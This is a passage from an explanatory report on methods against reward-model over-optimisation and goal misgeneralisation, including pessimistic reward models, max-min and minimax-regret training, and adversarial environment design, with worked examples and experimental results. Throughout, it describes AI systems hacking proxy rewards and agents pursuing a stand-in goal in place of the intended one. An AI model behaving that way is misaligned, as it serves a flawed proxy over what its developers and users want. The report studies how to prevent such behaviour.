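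Taking the minimum score helps when some but not all of the models overrate bad answers, and it hurts when models underrate good answers at random. Hahami and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Jacob Eisenstein and others, which found that the minimum can do worse than the mean if the ensemble is too small or its members are too alike. They attribute this to the minimum discarding every score except the lowest.

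Neither rule corrects an error that all the models share. If all ten overrate long answers, the mean and the minimum both reward length. This is the problem of the missing value function again, and it seems to be common. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), a review of the evidence on ensembles, reports that conservative rules can reduce over-optimisation substantially, especially when some of the human comparisons are mislabelled. Ensembles work better when their members differ in pretraining, the first stage of training on general text, than when they differ only in fine-tuning, but even then all the members share some failures.

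The same review describes a 2022 experiment in which Gleave and Irving used disagreement within an ensemble to choose which comparisons to ask people about. This worked no better than choosing at random. The disagreement was only weakly related to the models' errors, and Gleave and Irving attributed this partly to having fine-tuned every member from the same language model. Disagreement among near-copies is therefore a poor guide to what the system doesn't know, whichever decision rule uses it.

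### A reward model trained to be pessimistic

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, build the caution into a single reward model. Their method, PET (short for pessimistic reward fine-tuning), takes an ordinary reward model and trains it further on

$$\min_r \max_\pi \Big[V_r(\pi) - V_r(\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big] + \beta\, L(r)$$

Here $V_r(\pi)$ is the average score that reward model $r$ gives to policy $\pi$, and $L(r)$ measures how badly $r$ predicts the human comparisons. A larger $\beta$ in this formula means less pessimism.

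In each round, the language model generates $n$ answers to a prompt, and the current reward model selects the one it scores highest. Training then lowers that answer's score relative to an answer from the reference model. The second term penalises changes that make the reward model predict the human comparisons less accurately, so an answer can keep a high score only if the comparisons support it.

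Using best-of-$n$ answers makes the inner maximisation easy. Choosing among the $n$ answers with $r$ itself gives the highest possible score under $r$, so the algorithm doesn't have to train a second network as an opponent. Scores must be measured relative to the reference model because the comparisons fix only differences between scores. This also makes the reference model the status quo, with a value of 0 under every candidate.

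Xu and colleagues prove that the resulting policy falls short of any other best-of-$n$ policy by an amount that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of comparisons. The proof assumes that the reward model can represent the true reward, and it covers only other policies whose answers resemble those in the data.

They tested PET on a summarisation task with models of one billion parameters. A larger language model judged each summary against one that a person had written. When the system simply chose the best of 64 summaries, its win rate was 32.0 per cent with the ordinary reward model and 39.2 per cent with the pessimistic one. They also trained the language model with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm for this purpose:

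| Win rate against human summaries | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic reward model | 36.0% | 40.8% |

The 7.2 per cent is the result of unchecked over-optimisation, which the pessimistic reward model prevents. But the best result with PET is hardly better than the best result without it, so on this task the pessimism mostly replaced the KL penalty. Using both was worse than using either alone. PET does show that a language model can move a long way from its starting point without getting worse. The KL divergence of the 40.8 per cent policy was 114, compared with 9.2 for the ordinary method.

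On a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, PET with PPO scored 98.3 per cent and the best rival method scored 95.0. Neither task's evaluation uses the pessimistic score that PET trains on, so these results are more informative than an improvement in the worst-case score would be. However, the summarisation judge is also a language model and may miss some flaws.

### Every reward correlated with the proxy

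PET still needs the human comparisons. The max-min method of Liu and colleagues needs only a proxy reward and a reference policy. If $\rho$ is the chosen correlation with the proxy $\hat R$, a reward function $R$ belongs to their hypothesis set when

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[R] = 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[R^2] = 1, \qquad \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[R\hat R] = \rho$$

where the averages are over the situations the reference policy visits, and $\hat R$ also has mean 0 and variance 1. This set is infinite, but its worst member has a simple form. Any $R$ in the set equals $\rho\hat R + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,N$, where $N$ is a part that has no correlation with the proxy. The adversary controls only $N$, and does most damage by penalising whatever the policy does more often than the reference policy for reasons the proxy can't explain. The worst-case value of a policy is then

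$$\rho\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat R] - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\text{ref}) - \mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat R]^2}$$

The term $\chi^2$ measures how far the policy's visitation frequencies differ from those of the reference policy.

Suppose the reference policy divides its time equally among four situations, and the proxy reward is 1 in two of them and −1 in the other two. One policy divides its time equally between the two situations with reward 1, and another spends all its time in just one of them. Both have a proxy reward of 1, but with $\rho = 0.4$, the worst-case value is 0.4 for the first policy and about −0.90 for the second. The max-min method treats favoring one of two situations with the same proxy reward as a warning sign of reward hacking, because the proxy gives no reason to favor either.

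If the true reward is in the set, the formula also gives a lower bound on how much the policy improves on the reference policy, measured by the true reward. The policy must also avoid every situation that the reference policy never enters, because the correlation doesn't constrain rewards there. The reference policy scores 0, so an exact solution can't be worse than it.

Liu and colleagues compare their method with ORPO (occupancy-regularised policy optimisation), an earlier method that maximises the proxy reward minus a multiple of $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. ORPO therefore penalises any departure from the reference policy, including the part that simply follows the proxy. There were five test environments:

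- **Traffic.** The proxy rewards speed, while the true reward depends on commuting time.
- **Pandemic.** The proxy omits the political cost of restrictions.
- **Glucose.** The proxy is the expected cost of a diabetic patient's care, while the true reward depends on blood sugar.
- **Tomato.** The proxy counts watered tomatoes, with a bonus for standing at the sprinkler.
- **Language model.** A reward model with 70 million parameters is the proxy, and one with 8 billion provides the true reward.

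| Environment | True reward: reference | True reward: ORPO | True reward: max-min | Worst case: ORPO | Worst case: max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Glucose (true reward in thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomato | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

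The worst-case columns measure what the max-min method optimises and ORPO doesn't, so the large gaps there mainly confirm that the training worked as intended. On the true reward, ORPO scores higher in three environments and max-min in two. ORPO had some advantage, because its developers used the true reward to choose its settings, and nobody would know the true reward in practice. Even so, ORPO scored below the reference policy in the pandemic task, while max-min scored above it. Liu and colleagues tried an ensemble of reward models only in the language-model task, where it scored 16.12, lower than both ORPO and max-min.

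All five worst-case figures for max-min are negative, while the reference policy's worst case is 0 by construction. By the max-min criterion, then, every trained policy was worse than no training, yet the true reward rose in all five environments. The policies probably missed the exact solution because training relied on approximations. The gap between the worst-case figures and the true reward suggests that the set contains reward functions that score these policies much lower than the true one does.

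A second version gives a more useful guarantee by narrowing the candidates to weighted sums of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between vehicles, with no negative weights. The worst case over the proxy's own features rises to 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic, but it falls to −0.12 and −0.17 when the set also includes the features that only the true reward uses. This version also had the highest true reward in the pandemic task, at −9.9. A developer can read the adversary's weights to see where the proxy is vulnerable. In traffic, most of the weight is on the distance between vehicles.

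The choice of $\rho$ matters more than the choice between max-min and ORPO. In the traffic task, the max-min policy had a true reward of −750 with $\rho$ at 0.3, but −1,428 at 0.1 and −1,337 at 0.9, both far below the reference policy's. If $\rho$ is too low, training accounts for absurd rewards, and if it is too high, training relies too heavily on the proxy. Liu and colleagues suggest starting with a moderate value, or estimating $\rho$ from a sample of situations where someone can supply the true reward.

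The paper also proposes, but does not test, minimising regret over $\rho$. The agent would compare its worst case at each $\rho$ with the best worst case attainable at that $\rho$, and minimise the largest shortfall. This would apply regret to the uncertainty about $\rho$ but still apply maximin to the rewards.

### Minimising regret over the reward model's errors

Wang and colleagues apply regret directly to the rewards in a method called distributionally robust regret optimisation (DRRO). It starts from one reward model's scores $\hat r_1, \dots, \hat r_n$ for the possible answers to a prompt, and lets an adversary change them by a total of at most $\delta$. (They define the allowed changes through distances between probability distributions over rewards, and prove that this reduces to the limit on the total change.) The true reward in their model is an average over all users, so the method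 protects against errors in estimating that average, but does not protect users whose preferences differ from the average.

If the language model gives answer $i$ the probability $\pi_i$, its largest regret is

$$\delta + \max_i\big(\hat r_i - \delta\pi_i\big) - \sum_i \pi_i \hat r_i$$

The adversary's best attack is to use its whole budget to raise the score of the one answer that combines a high score with a low probability under the language model. Neglecting that answer would produce the most regret.

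Take three answers with scores of 1, 0.6 and 0 and a budget of 1:

| Rule | Probabilities | Average score | Lowest possible value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the scores (expected value) | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Minimax regret | 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Maximin | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

To check the 0.42, suppose the adversary raises the top answer from 1 to 2. The regret policy then earns $0.7\times2 + 0.3\times0.6 = 1.58$, which is 0.42 less than the best possible 2. If the adversary instead raises the middle answer from 0.6 to 1.6, the policy earns 1.18, again 0.42 less than the best possible 1.6.

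Maximin maximises the average score minus $\delta$ times the largest probability, because the adversary does the most harm by lowering the score of the most likely answer. To avoid having a single most likely answer, maximin gives the two highest-scoring answers equal probability, regardless of which scored higher.

The two rules also respond differently to a larger budget. Both always give the top answer up to a budget of 0.4. Just above 0.4, maximin jumps to an even split between the top two answers, and above 1.6 to an even split among all three. Minimax regret shifts gradually, and at a budget of 4 its probabilities of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 still follow the ranking. With an unlimited budget, it too would give every answer the same probability. A real language model would then choose at random among all possible strings of text, nearly all of them gibberish. As with $\rho$, a very large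 set mostly adds candidates that no sensible person would consider.

Wang and colleagues prove that if the reward model ranks the answers correctly, even with the wrong distances between them, minimax regret does at least as well as maximin by the true reward. This is an advantage over maximin because reward models learn rankings from comparisons more reliably than they learn distances. But when the ranking is right, always giving the top answer does better still, so the result isn't an argument for hedging. If the ranking is wrong and people prefer the middle answer, maximin's even split does better than the regret policy.

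Under maximin, the bound on regret grows with how often the best policy gives answers that the training data hardly covers. Under DRRO, it grows with how much plausible rival policies differ on such answers, so an error that affects them equally cancels out. The DRRO bound is often tighter, but it can be looser if the rival policies favour quite different answers.

Minimax regret is usually hard to compute over a large set of rewards. It is easy here because Wang and colleagues treat a complete answer as one action and let the errors on each prompt vary independently, so each prompt becomes a separate one-step problem. This separation is exact only if the language model can adjust its answers to each prompt without changing its answers to the others, which a real model can't do because the same parameters produce all its answers.

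### From the formula to a training method

No one can list every answer to a prompt, so the algorithm samples 16 and adds a bonus to some of their scores:

$$\tilde r_i = \hat r_i + \delta\,\sigma_i, \qquad \sigma_i \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{\hat r_i - \delta\pi_i}{\tau}\right)$$

The bonus goes mainly to answers with high scores and low probabilities, the ones the adversary would attack. In the three-answer example, if a language model always gave the top answer and $\tau$ were small, nearly the whole bonus would go to the middle answer. The middle answer's score would rise from 0.6 to almost 1.6, and training would shift probability towards it until the top and middle answers were equally exposed to attack, at probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. This method is cautious because it rewards the model for keeping some probability on good alternatives, whereas the PET and max-min methods lower the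 scores of answers whose scores are less trustworthy.

The temperature $\tau$ determines how widely the algorithm spreads the bonus. A "hard" version gives all of it to one sampled answer. In the "soft dynamic" version, the budget also grows with the KL divergence from the starting model, because the reward model is expected to become less reliable as answers move away from its training data. Since a whole answer usually has a tiny probability, the algorithm rescales the probabilities within each group of 16 to keep the numbers workable. This rescaling is a heuristic, and the exact minimax solution doesn't automatically carry over to the trained model.

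The bonus adds very little computation to GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common training algorithm that compares each answer's score with the others in its group.

### How the regret method performed

Wang and colleagues trained a small language model, with half a billion parameters, on prompts from a public dataset about helpful and harmless answers. The proxy was a reward model with 184 million parameters. A larger reward model served as the gold standard and agreed with the proxy on 85.7 per cent of pairs of answers. They ran each method with five random seeds for 300 updates and recorded the highest gold reward it reached, as an improvement over the starting model:

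| Method | Peak gold reward | Proxy reward at that point |
|---|---|---|
| DRRO, soft dynamic | 1.43 | 2.53 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| DRRO, hard | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| Ensemble, mean minus variance | 1.00 | 2.66 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 2.55 |
| Maximin over the same kind of set | 0.79 | 2.55 |

GRPO and PPO optimise the proxy reward without allowing for its errors. The regret method beat both, and the maximin version did worse than either. None of the methods trains on the gold reward, so this comparison avoids the circularity of a worst-case score. It is the most direct evidence so far that minimising regret can help where maximin is too cautious.

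The hard version of DRRO scored below both GRPO and PPO, so the gain also depended on spreading the bonus and letting the budget grow. The maximin version used a fixed budget, which may account for some of the gap between 0.79 and 1.43. Comparing maximin with the hard version, which scored 1.17, probably gives a better estimate of the effect of changing the rule.

Wang and colleagues also set the KL penalty, the usual protection against over-optimisation, to zero for every method, because they wanted to see how each one coped with over-optimisation. In the PET experiments, the same penalty raised PPO's win rate from 7.2 to 40.2 per cent. The table therefore doesn't show whether DRRO would beat PPO or GRPO with a well-chosen penalty.

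The ensembles' low scores need similar caution. Their five members were small models of different kinds rather than versions of the proxy that the other methods used, so the comparison changes the reward models as well as the rule. Wang and colleagues also implemented an ensemble that takes the minimum, but left it out of the main results.

The gold reward also had some influence on the results. The experiment used it to label the 20,000 comparisons for fine-tuning the proxy, to help choose DRRO's settings, and to identify each method's peak. A developer without a gold reward model wouldn't know when to stop training, and the gold reward can decline under every method, including DRRO, once the language model has moved far enough from its starting point.

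How much DRRO helps depends on the quality of the proxy. With a cruder proxy that agreed with the gold model on 73.6 per cent of pairs, over-optimisation was more severe and the methods differed more. With one that agreed on 95.2 per cent, all the methods performed about equally well. Regret seems most useful when the reward model is informative but still makes frequent mistakes. It is an open question whether the reward models behind much larger language models fall into that range. Measuring agreement on ordinary pairs of answers may not settle it, because over-optimisation leads to unusual answers.

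## Does training against worst-case regret teach the intended goal?

An agent can learn the wrong goal even from a reward that was right throughout training, whereas over-optimisation starts from a wrong score. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin. The coin was always in the same place during training, and when the researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. In such cases of *goal misgeneralisation*, the agent keeps its skills in new situations but uses them to pursue a different goal that led to much the same behaviour as the intended goal in training.

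In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues study how well each decision rule prevents this. In their main example, a mouse earns a reward for reaching cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese is usually in the top left corner, so "go to the corner" works nearly as well as "go to the cheese".

Unlike in the wetland example, the trainer here knows the right reward function but not which mazes the mouse will meet later, so the rules apply to a list of situations instead of candidate value functions. The mouse can also see which maze it is in, whereas the wetland AI can't see whether F or W is right. A single policy can therefore be best in every maze, with a largest regret of 0.

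Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 90 per cent of training mazes and elsewhere in 1 per cent, and walls cut the mouse off from it in the other 9 per cent. (These numbers are invented.)

| Policy | Cheese in corner | Cheese elsewhere | Cheese cut off | Average | Lowest | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the cheese | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.91 | 0 | 0 |
| Go to the corner | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 1 |
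| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first two policies have almost the same average, and all three have the same lowest reward. The right policy is far ahead of both others only when they are compared by largest regret.

### Two theorems

Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a situation *distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the stand-in goal scores more than $C$ below the best policy under the intended goal. In a *non-distinguishing* situation, every policy that is optimal for the stand-in goal is also optimal for the intended one, so training there gives the agent no reason to reject the stand-in. Let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing situations in training and $\beta$ their share after training. The danger is greatest when $\alpha$ is close to 0 and $\beta$ is close to 1.

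Training rarely finds the exact optimum, so the theorems cover any policy within $\varepsilon$ of it. The first theorem concerns expected value, with returns between 0 and 1. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, some policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best training average pursues the stand-in goal perfectly after training and then falls more than $\beta C$ short of the best. This policy is within $\varepsilon$ in training because it loses nothing in non-distinguishing situations and at most 1 in each distinguishing one, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.01$, $\beta = 0.9$ and $C = 0.8$, a policy that loses at most 0.01 in training could lose more than 0.72 afterwards, though the theorem doesn't show that training will produce such a policy.

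Because one policy can be optimal in every situation, the smallest achievable value of the largest regret is 0. Under minimax regret, a policy within $\varepsilon$ of this optimum therefore falls short of the best by at most $\varepsilon$ in every situation, and so in any mix of situations. If the adversary only finds situations whose regret is within $\eta$ of the largest, the bound becomes $\varepsilon + \eta$. Conversely, a policy that falls only slightly short of the best under every possible mix must nearly minimise the largest regret.

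But the same $\varepsilon$ is a much stricter requirement in the second theorem. A policy within 0.02 of the best average can fail completely in 2 per cent of situations, while a policy with a largest regret of 0.02 can't fail completely in any. A trainer who could maximise the average exactly would also get every situation in the training mix right. The theorems therefore compare the failures each objective allows when training is imperfect, but they don't establish whether an algorithm can get the largest regret that low.

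### Training with an adversary

In 2020 Michael Dennis and colleagues proposed a way to train an agent against worst-case regret, called *unsupervised environment design*. A "teacher" program chooses mazes to maximise the regret of a "student" agent, and the student learns to earn as much reward as it can in them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) gives the main theoretical result, that the student has a minimax-regret policy if neither side can improve any further. The best possible reward in a maze is usually unknown, so Dennis and colleagues trained a second agent and estimated regret by how much more reward it earned than the student. Researchers had promoted the method as a way to train more capable agents efficiently, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues used it to influence which goal an agent learns.

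They built three tasks on 13-by-13 grids:

- **Cheese in the corner.** This is the task described above.
- **Cheese on a dish.** The cheese usually sits on a dish, and the stand-in goal is to reach the dish. The agent's input shows the dish in six layers and the cheese in one, which makes the dish more prominent.
- **Keys and chests.** Opening a chest earns a reward and uses up a key. Most training mazes have 3 keys and 10 chests, so it makes sense to collect every key. In distinguishing mazes, with 10 keys and 3 chests, doing so wastes time.

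The expected-value method, *domain randomisation*, draws mazes from a fixed mix. The two regret-based methods store mazes with high estimated regret. PLR (prioritised level replay) can only reuse mazes it has already drawn from the mix, while ACCEL also makes small edits to stored mazes. In the main experiments, these edits couldn't turn a non-distinguishing maze into a distinguishing one.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues estimated regret in two ways. The first treats the highest reward the agent has earned in a maze as the best possible. The second calculates the best possible reward exactly, which is feasible only because the tasks are simple. Every method trained the agent for the same number of steps, but the regret-based methods took nearly twice as long because they also tried out mazes to estimate regret.

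### What the agents learned

In the corner and keys tasks, domain randomisation taught the stand-in goal unless about 10 per cent of the training mazes were distinguishing. In the dish task, the threshold was about 1 per cent. When 1 per cent of the mazes in the corner task were distinguishing, all the regret-based methods taught the intended goal. ACCEL with exact regret did so in all three tasks at every positive share tested, down to one maze in 100,000. The adversary found the rare distinguishing mazes and used them far more often than they occurred in the mix.

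The agents that failed still did well in ordinary mazes, but in distinguishing mazes they went for the corner or the dish, or collected too many keys. Longer training helped domain randomisation only a little. In the dish task, domain randomisation eventually overcame the problem when one maze in 1,000 was distinguishing. When distinguishing mazes were rarer, it still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million.

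The regret-based methods also failed. All except ACCEL with exact regret taught the stand-in goal when the share of distinguishing mazes fell below some positive threshold. When the mix contained none, the adversary had no such mazes to select. A version of ACCEL whose edits could move the cheese anywhere solved this problem, even starting from a mix without distinguishing mazes. Maps of the corner task also showed that some trained agents failed when the cheese was in particular positions.

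The worst failure was in the keys task, where ACCEL with the first estimate of regret did worse than domain randomisation. When chests are scarce, an agent rarely opens many of them by chance. If it has never opened more than one chest in a maze where it could open three, the estimate is calculated as if one were the maximum, so it understates the regret. The adversary then gives the agent too little training on the mazes it most needs.

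The stand-in's prominence also matters. Even domain randomisation was fairly robust when the dish was in one layer instead of six. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar effect in 108 agents that learned to reach objects of a given shape and colour. Shape generally influenced later choices more than colour did. Agents retrained on a second object kept their preferences for features of the first. An adversary introduced late in training might therefore have trouble removing a stand-in goal learned early, though Brown and Young didn't test this.

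Training may also favour the stand-in because it is simpler. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) argues that training can favour a misaligned policy over the optimal one if the misaligned policy is simpler by enough to offset its extra regret. An adversary increases that extra regret by choosing mazes where "go to the corner" does badly.

### Why maximin taught the agent almost nothing

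Abdel Sadek and colleagues also changed the adversary to look for mazes with the lowest reward instead of the highest regret. The resulting agents did badly even in ordinary mazes. An agent that never earns a reward has nothing to learn from, and in the corner task, for most training mixes, about 80 per cent of the mazes in the adversary's store were unsolvable, compared with about 18 per cent of the ordinary mazes it started from.

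An unsolvable maze affects maximin much as the gloomy candidate did in the wetland example, because its value is 0 whatever the agent does. Its regret is also 0, because even the best policy can't reach the cheese, so under minimax regret the adversary has no reason to choose it.

Removing the unsolvable mazes would help maximin in theory. Each step in the corner task reduces the reward by only 0.1 per cent, so even a route of 128 steps, the longest allowed, earns a reward of about 0.88. An exact maximin policy would then have to earn at least that much in every maze, so it could not go to the corner and ignore the cheese. (This calculation is original to this report.) But the adversary could still choose mazes that the agent never solves in practice, and in a complex task it may be impossible to distinguish those from unsolvable ones.

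### Estimating regret without the best policy

The same difficulty affects newer estimates of regret. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, note that one common estimate favours mazes where the agent does better than it expected, although agents usually do worse than they expected in hard mazes. Another estimate requires at least one very successful attempt. Their own estimate compares the highest value the agent predicts during an attempt with what comes later. If the agent's position looks worth 0.8 at one point and 0.1 soon after, the estimate is about 0.7. Training with this estimate produced more capable agents than training with the earlier ones, especially in large environments.

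But the predictions may be too high for unsolvable mazes, so Mead and colleagues score any maze the agent has never solved as zero. This rule could make goal misgeneralisation harder to correct. A mouse that always goes to the corner may never solve a maze where the cheese is elsewhere, and the rule would then discard the mazes that could correct it.

*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) chooses tasks for their *learnability* instead of estimating regret. A common measure is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate, so tasks it solves half the time score highest. This measure also gives zero to a maze the agent always fails. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) describes a further practical problem with any method that adapts the mix of tasks. The values the agent is trying to predict change as the mix changes.

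### When the agent can't see which situation it is in

The second theorem weakens if the agent can't tell situations apart. Suppose some mazes end in two identical doors, with cheese behind either the left or the right one. No policy can keep its regret below 1/2 in both cases. In ordinary mazes, a policy that reaches the cheese only half the time then has the same largest regret as one that always reaches it, so minimax regret gives the agent no reason to improve in those mazes.

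Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, observed this stagnation in experiments, because the adversary kept choosing situations where no policy could reduce regret further. Their method, ReMiDi, selects among the minimax-regret policies and continues learning in other situations.

This limits how far the result applies to an AI uncertain about human values. The wetland AI can't get its largest regret below 8/3, even by randomising, because it doesn't know which candidate is right. The guarantee of being nearly optimal in every case depends on information the AI doesn't have.

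### Rewards and situations the trainer must supply

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward reliably distinguishes situations, and acknowledge that this assumption may fail in practice. Alice's reward took no account of lava, so the value it gives lava is arbitrary. An adversary that measured regret by that reward might find the lava and train the robot intensively on the arbitrary value. Regret-based training can therefore make an agent pursue the written reward more faithfully, but it can't correct that reward.

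The trainer must also be able to produce situations where the intended goal and the wrong goal require different behavior. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers two goals with the same optimal policies in every training situation. If training can produce any capable agent that is optimal in those situations, it can produce one with the wrong goal. Minimax regret doesn't help, because that agent has zero regret in every situation the adversary can produce. It is easy to move the cheese in a simulated maze, but much harder to simulate how a society would respond to a new AI system, and errors in the simulation could hide the situations that distinguish the two goals.

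Even an accurate regret guarantee doesn't show whether the remaining loss is serious. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proposes comparing an agent's performance with two other reference points: the value if nobody deploys the agent, and the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. In the paper's grid-world example, these are about 7.8 and 0. If the best policy there were worth 9, a regret of at most 1 would guarantee an improvement on having no agent. A regret limit of 6 would allow an outcome worth only 3, less than half the value people would have had without the agent.

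Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, deal with rare situations without using regret. They describe a driving system whose average score rises because it improves slightly on wide roads, even though it gets much worse at rare hazards. To prevent this, they give each requirement its own test situations and its own limit on acceptable loss, so smoother driving can't make up for hitting an obstacle. This doesn't require knowing the best policy, but somebody has to think of the requirements. An adversary looking for high regret could find a hazard nobody had listed, provided the simulator can produce it and the reward penalises it.
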